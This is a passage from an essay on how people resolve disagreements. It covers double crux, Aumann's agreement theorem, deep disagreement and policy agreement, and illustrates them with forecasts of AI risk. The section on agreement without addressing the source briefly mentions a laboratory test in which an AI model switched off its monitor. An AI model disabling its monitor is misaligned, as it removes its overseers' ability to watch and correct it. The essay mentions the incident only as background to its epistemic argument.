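Double crux is one technique for finding such a source. Sabien (2017) described it in *Double Crux* for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both. In Sabien's example, they disagree about whether pupils should wear uniforms. One thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is wishful thinking. If either changed their mind about this effect, they would also change their mind about uniforms.

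The procedure has five steps:

1. The two people find something they disagree about.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. "Steve should be more sociable" might become "Steve should have said hello to us yesterday".
3. Each looks for their own cruxes, and they compare lists to find one they share.
4. Each imagines the shared crux turning out true and then false, and checks that they really would change their mind.
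5. They repeat the process, often starting from the crux they have just found, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Sabien admits that the search for cruxes is the weakest part of the method, because on some topics a person's position soon feels too fundamental to break down. Core intuitions feel much like that to the people who hold them. When asking "why?" doesn't produce an answer, Sabien suggests making predictions instead. Someone who can't say why they like uniforms may be able to describe the better school they imagine, and so notice what they expect uniforms to do.

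Sabien also thinks that finding a double crux is progress even before anyone settles it, because both people now agree on what the answer depends on. A commenter on *Double Crux* objected that two claims that must both be true or both be false are logically equivalent, so one can't explain the other. Even if so, one claim can be much easier to check. A school has no direct way to measure whether uniforms are a good idea, but it could count how often pupils mock each other's clothes.

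Lewis (2017) raised a more serious objection in *Contra double crux*. He thinks that reasonable people's views on complicated questions usually rest on many considerations, so cruxes are rare and double cruxes much rarer. If two people each have a single crux on one topic in five, independently of each other, they will both have one on only one topic in 25, and their cruxes may differ. Lewis gives the example of the argument that a good God would not permit so much evil. If he came to think it failed, he would still doubt that God exists, and a believer who came to accept it might go on believing for other reasons.

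Lewis also proposed a test for whether a claimed crux is real. If giving up one claim would make someone give up another, they should be at least as confident of the first as of the second. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60 percent sure that it would cause a recession, can't be relying entirely on the recession. He offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by careful reasoners would fail this test. The test doesn't apply to most cruxes in disputes about AI, which are cruxes in a looser sense: changing your mind about one would substantially change your confidence in the disputed conclusion.

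Sabien replied that Lewis was describing unusually careful people, and that most people's beliefs depend on one main consideration, with others added afterwards. The original post had also allowed for two people who each have something like eight considerations, any five of which would be enough. In CFAR's workshop data, about half of the participants had found a double crux. Sabien also reported an informal trial in which half of a workshop learned double crux and the other half discussed how arguments go wrong. The first group did noticeably better at resolving disagreements later. But only that group had been pressed to turn a disagreement into concrete predictions, which might explain the difference. Lewis also pointed out that CFAR was judging its own product.

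Eli Tyre, who taught the technique at CFAR, agreed with much of Lewis's criticism but gave the best reason to expect a crux beneath many considerations. A person has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If they learned they were on the moon, all of these would become irrelevant at once. Tyre thinks many stubborn disagreements are like one between someone who assumes they are on Earth and someone who assumes they are on the moon. These disagreements are hard to resolve because neither person thinks to mention their assumption.

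Lewis prefers the way he has seen very good philosophers argue. Each gives the considerations that most influence their view, and they first discuss the ones that seem most likely to change someone's mind. For example, a utilitarian judges actions by their consequences, while a deontologist thinks some actions are wrong whatever their consequences. Even if both know that this is why they disagree about euthanasia, they may discuss something else, because neither expects to give up a whole moral theory after one conversation. They can make progress without discussing the source of their disagreement, though they may not reach full agreement.

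### Agreement that leaves the source alone

Strong evidence can also produce agreement without anyone addressing the source of the disagreement. After the laboratory test in which an AI model switched off its monitor, Ruth put the chance of losing control at 53 percent and Colin put it at 10. Suppose they then learn something that both consider 1,000 times as likely if control will fail as if it won't. Ruth's estimate rises to 99.9 percent and Colin's to 99.1, though neither has mentioned boilers or clever opponents. Their estimates converge only because they interpret the new evidence in the same way, which they hadn't done with the laboratory test.

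Some philosophers think Ruth and Colin should move closer together simply because they have learned that they disagree. Ranalli (2020), in *Rationally Maintaining a Worldview*, contrasts this "conciliatory" view with the "steadfast" view that people may sometimes keep their fundamental principles when others reject them. On the conciliatory view, Ruth should give some weight to Colin's principles even if she doesn't share them. If they gave each other equal weight, they might both settle at around 30 percent without learning where the other's number came from. But if Colin's intuition is mistaken, moving towards his forecast makes Ruth's worse.

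### Converging by exchanging probabilities

Sabien's later handbook version of *Double Crux* names Aumann's agreement theorem among the ideas behind the technique. The theorem also challenges the premise that people can't deal with what they haven't stated. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. "Common knowledge" means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

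A card game adapted from one of Aumann's examples shows how two people can reach this point. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ruth and Colin want to know the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. The dealer privately tells Ruth whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and privately tells Colin whether it is the 4. Both know what kind of hint the other gets. The card is the 1, so Ruth hears "low" and Colin hears "not the 4".

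1. Ruth says 1/2, since the card is either the 1 or the 2. Colin learns nothing from this, because she would also have said 1/2 if she had heard "high pair".
2. Colin says 1/3, since the 1, 2 and 3 are all possible. This tells Ruth that the card isn't the 4, which she already knew.
3. Ruth says 1/2 again. If she had heard "high pair", Colin's answer would have told her that the card was the 3, and she would now have said 0. Colin can therefore rule out the 3.
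4. Colin says 1/2, and they agree.

Neither has revealed their hint. Ruth changed Colin's mind by repeating a number that had told him nothing the first time.

The theorem's proof starts with all the possibilities that remain open once both numbers are common knowledge. Ruth's possible hints divide these possibilities into groups. She would give the same number after each hint, so that number is the average probability over all the possibilities. By the same reasoning, Colin's number is also an average over all of them. If they started with the same prior, the two averages are the same, so their numbers are equal.

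Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people with the same prior will always reach agreement by stating their probabilities back and forth, if each could have received only a finite number of different hints. According to Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, the number of bits they need to exchange doesn't depend on how much they know. They need on the order of 100 bits to get their probabilities within 0.1 of each other, and on the order of 10,000 to get within 0.01.

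In practice, people can rarely settle a disagreement by exchanging only probabilities. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that each person has to work out what the other might have seen, and that a human who hears "my credence is now 70 percent" soon runs out of ideas. The review also shows that two people can agree without learning all they could from each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and want to know whether the numbers match. Each puts the chance at one in six, so they already agree and can learn nothing more from each other's probabilities. But if Alice says that she rolled a 6, Bob knows whether the numbers match.

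### Why a common prior may be missing

The theorem's assumption of a common prior is stronger than it sounds. In the card game, suppose Ruth thinks all four cards are equally likely, but Colin thinks the dealer picks the 2 three times as often as any other card. Each knows what the other thinks about the dealer. Ruth again says 1/2. Colin now says 1/5, because the 2 counts three times as much as the 1 or the 3. When Ruth repeats 1/2, Colin rules out the 3 and says 1/4. They now have the same information about the card but still disagree, and all they have left to discuss is why Colin distrusts the dealer.

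A prior in Aumann's sense also covers how likely each piece of evidence would be if a claim were true or false. So Ruth and Colin had different priors even when they both put the chance of losing control at 10 percent, because their core intuitions led them to expect different things from a machine in testing.

Whether people can reach agreement by sharing only their probabilities therefore depends on where their intuitions come from. Aumann wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they have "innate" differences in their priors. An intuition can be a summary of information. If Colin has spent 30 years watching engineers repair machines, Ruth can learn something about what he has seen from his confidence, even if he can't describe it. Similarly, Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he thought his own confidence came from long practice.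 But someone with a bad theory can be just as confident, so Ruth would need a reason to trust Colin's experience, and hearing about it would help.

Some people doubt that rational people should respect any difference in priors. Aaronson considers the argument that each difference comes from an earlier influence, such as a career, a teacher or, ultimately, a person's genes. Someone who knows that different genes would have given them the opposite opinion may wonder why they should prefer their own. The argument is a good reason for humility, but Ruth can't use it to work out how much to change her opinions. She would have to know which of them came from accidents and which from evidence, and she can't check an intuition for this until she notices she has it.

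### Deep disagreement

Some philosophers think that stating an intuition can be useless as well as unnecessary. Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) begins with ordinary arguments. A driver explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last, and his companion answers that they should pick up the ice cream last because it will melt. They can argue because they agree on much that neither mentions, including where the local streets go and that rotten fish is unpleasant. People in ordinary arguments also share ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can check the record book, and neither asks why anyone should trust it.

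Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between the principles that make up this background. It need not be heated, and both people can be unbiased, consistent and well informed. In the abortion dispute, they may agree that human life is sacred and on when a fetus's heart starts to beat, but still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. He argues that reasoning can't settle such a disagreement because reasoning relies on common ground that the two sides lack.

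He took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in *On Certainty* that some propositions are exempt from doubt and are "as it were like hinges" on which people's questions turn. Wittgenstein imagined meeting people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. He wrote that he could give them reasons, but that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

Fogelin rejected the proposal that opponents should state their background principles and discuss them directly, though he found it tempting. Someone's belief that a fetus has a soul, for example, is part of a tradition, a faith and a way of life whose parts support one another, so an opponent can't refute it separately. If he was right, two people could state their intuitions perfectly and learn only how much they disagree.

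Only parts of the dispute about AI risk are deep. Most of the core intuitions are not hinges, because people can doubt them and find evidence about them. One participant in the 2023 study changed their forecast after looking again at what had happened to other human species. Yudkowsky and Christiano accepted the mathematical olympiad's marking as baseball fans accept the record book. The disagreement over how far to trust a theoretical argument with no track record is closer to a clash of hinges, because any reason for trusting such an argument might be another argument of the same kind.

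Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejected Fogelin's pessimism. Suppose two people disagree about who won the World Series in 1955, and each finds support in an equally good encyclopedia. Until they learn which encyclopedia is wrong, both should suspend judgement. Doing so resolves their disagreement, even though they still don't know who won. Feldman thinks the same is true of fundamental principles. A person's evidence, in the broadest sense, supports a principle, counts against it or does neither, so it always makes some attitude towards the principle reasonable. If two people share all their evidence and it favours neither side, both should suspend judgement.

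Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that resolving a disagreement takes more than matching attitudes. She also distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. Feldman answered the claim that fundamental principles are by nature closed to argument, but Fogelin may have meant that two people can't argue if they have too little in common. On that reading, Feldman wrongly takes for granted that the two can pool their evidence and see where it points, which they can't do if they can't agree on what counts as evidence. Guido Melchior suggests that philosophers stop defining deep disagreements by the kind of principle involved and ask directly which disagreements reason can't resolve.

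Suspending judgement is also less neutral about AI than about baseball. Even if Ruth and Colin agree that they don't know whether people will keep control, they still have to decide how worried to be. A government that treats every figure from 10 to 53 percent as reasonable would probably take precautions that Ruth already supports and Colin may think excessive.

People can therefore reason their way to agreement without stating their intuitions if they interpret strong evidence the same way or can infer what the other knows. But when they interpret the same evidence differently, they usually have to find out why before they can do better than averaging their views, and Fogelin's examples show that knowing why may not settle the disagreement.

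### Agreeing on what to do

People often agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized" in a 1995 article. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because a rare plant might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without deciding which of them is right. Sunstein thought courts and legislatures depend on such agreements because their members have limited time and will never share a complete moral theory. He also thought leaving fundamental principles out of a decision can show respect to the people who lose.

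The US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects worked in much this way in the 1970s. Congress set it up after the public learned of abuses in medical research such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Albert Jonsen, one of its 11 members, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a consultant to it, described its work in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). The commissioners included scientists, lawyers and theologians, with different religions or none. They usually agreed on specific questions about research, such as what risks researchers could ask children to take, but often disagreed when they explained their reasons.

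According to Jonsen and Toulmin, the commissioners compared hard cases with clear ones. Almost everyone accepted an experiment on a child if it was no riskier than a routine check-up, and the commissioners could then ask what changed as the risk grew or the benefit to the child shrank. They were more certain about the cases than about any principle that might justify their judgments. The commission later published three general principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), but these were broad enough for people with very different moral theories to accept.

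The commissioners could draw on many clear cases from medicine, but people who disagree about AI have no clear case of a superintelligent AI to compare others with. The commissioners may also have shared more intuitions than they realised, in which case their agreement shows only that they didn't have to state the intuitions they shared.

Still, Ruth and Colin can often agree on a policy even though their forecasts are far apart. Suppose they value the same things, and that audits of AI companies are justified if the chance of losing control is above 1 percent, while a ten-year pause is justified only above 30 percent. Ruth, at 53 percent, and Colin, at 10 percent, will both support audits, but only Ruth will support the pause. In the joint statement of 2025, both sides likewise supported outside audits but didn't address whether governments should slow AI down.

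Agreements of this kind can break when circumstances change. Ruth may support audits because she expects them to stop a dangerous model, and Colin because he expects them to reassure the public. If an audit finds something ambiguous, they will disagree about what to do next, and neither will have warned the other. People can agree on an action that suits them both without stating their intuitions, but they may have to state them when the choice of action depends on who is right, or when they want the agreement to hold if something unexpected happens.

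### Leaving the question to events

Events can decide a question even if nobody understands anyone's intuitions. Ehrlich and Simon needed only a list of metals, a date and a way to adjust for inflation to settle their bet. Stating intuitions first matters when choosing what to bet on. If each man had first said what his view depended on, they would have been less likely to choose the price of tin.

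The two people must also agree in advance on what would count as an answer. They can do this without stating their intuitions if the question is narrow enough, as it was for the mathematical olympiad. Agreeing is harder when the question is whether AI will cause human extinction. Only extinction would prove Colin wrong, and nobody would then be alive to settle the disagreement. If people survived until 2100, Ruth could say that the danger was still ahead. In the meantime, events can settle only smaller questions, and Ruth and Colin will need to know something about each other's intuitions to tell which of those matter.

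### Giving onlookers an accurate picture

The argument is strongest when the aim is to inform listeners. Someone who hears only that Ruth says 53 percent and Colin says 10 can't tell whether they know different facts, read the same facts differently or have misunderstood each other.

Tracking two people's forecasts over time doesn't reveal why they disagree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people with the same prior. The two could take turns saying 25 percent, twice each, then both jump to 75. One could also stay at a fixed number while the other swung back and forth. The only exception is that if one person claims to be certain, the other must agree at once. An onlooker who sees two forecasts stay apart for weeks therefore can't conclude from the numbers alone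 that either person is stubborn or foolish. Real people don't reason this perfectly, so a long stalemate is still some evidence that something else is wrong, but it doesn't reveal what.

To learn that, onlookers need someone to state what each view rests on. Someone other than Ruth or Colin can do this. Sotala did much of it for Hanson and Yudkowsky, and a good interviewer or moderator could do it during a debate. But an outsider can easily attribute the wrong intuition to someone, so Ruth and Colin should at least check the description. If they find that no single assumption explains much, the most accurate account may be a list of their ten pieces of evidence, with the weight Ruth and Colin each give to every item.
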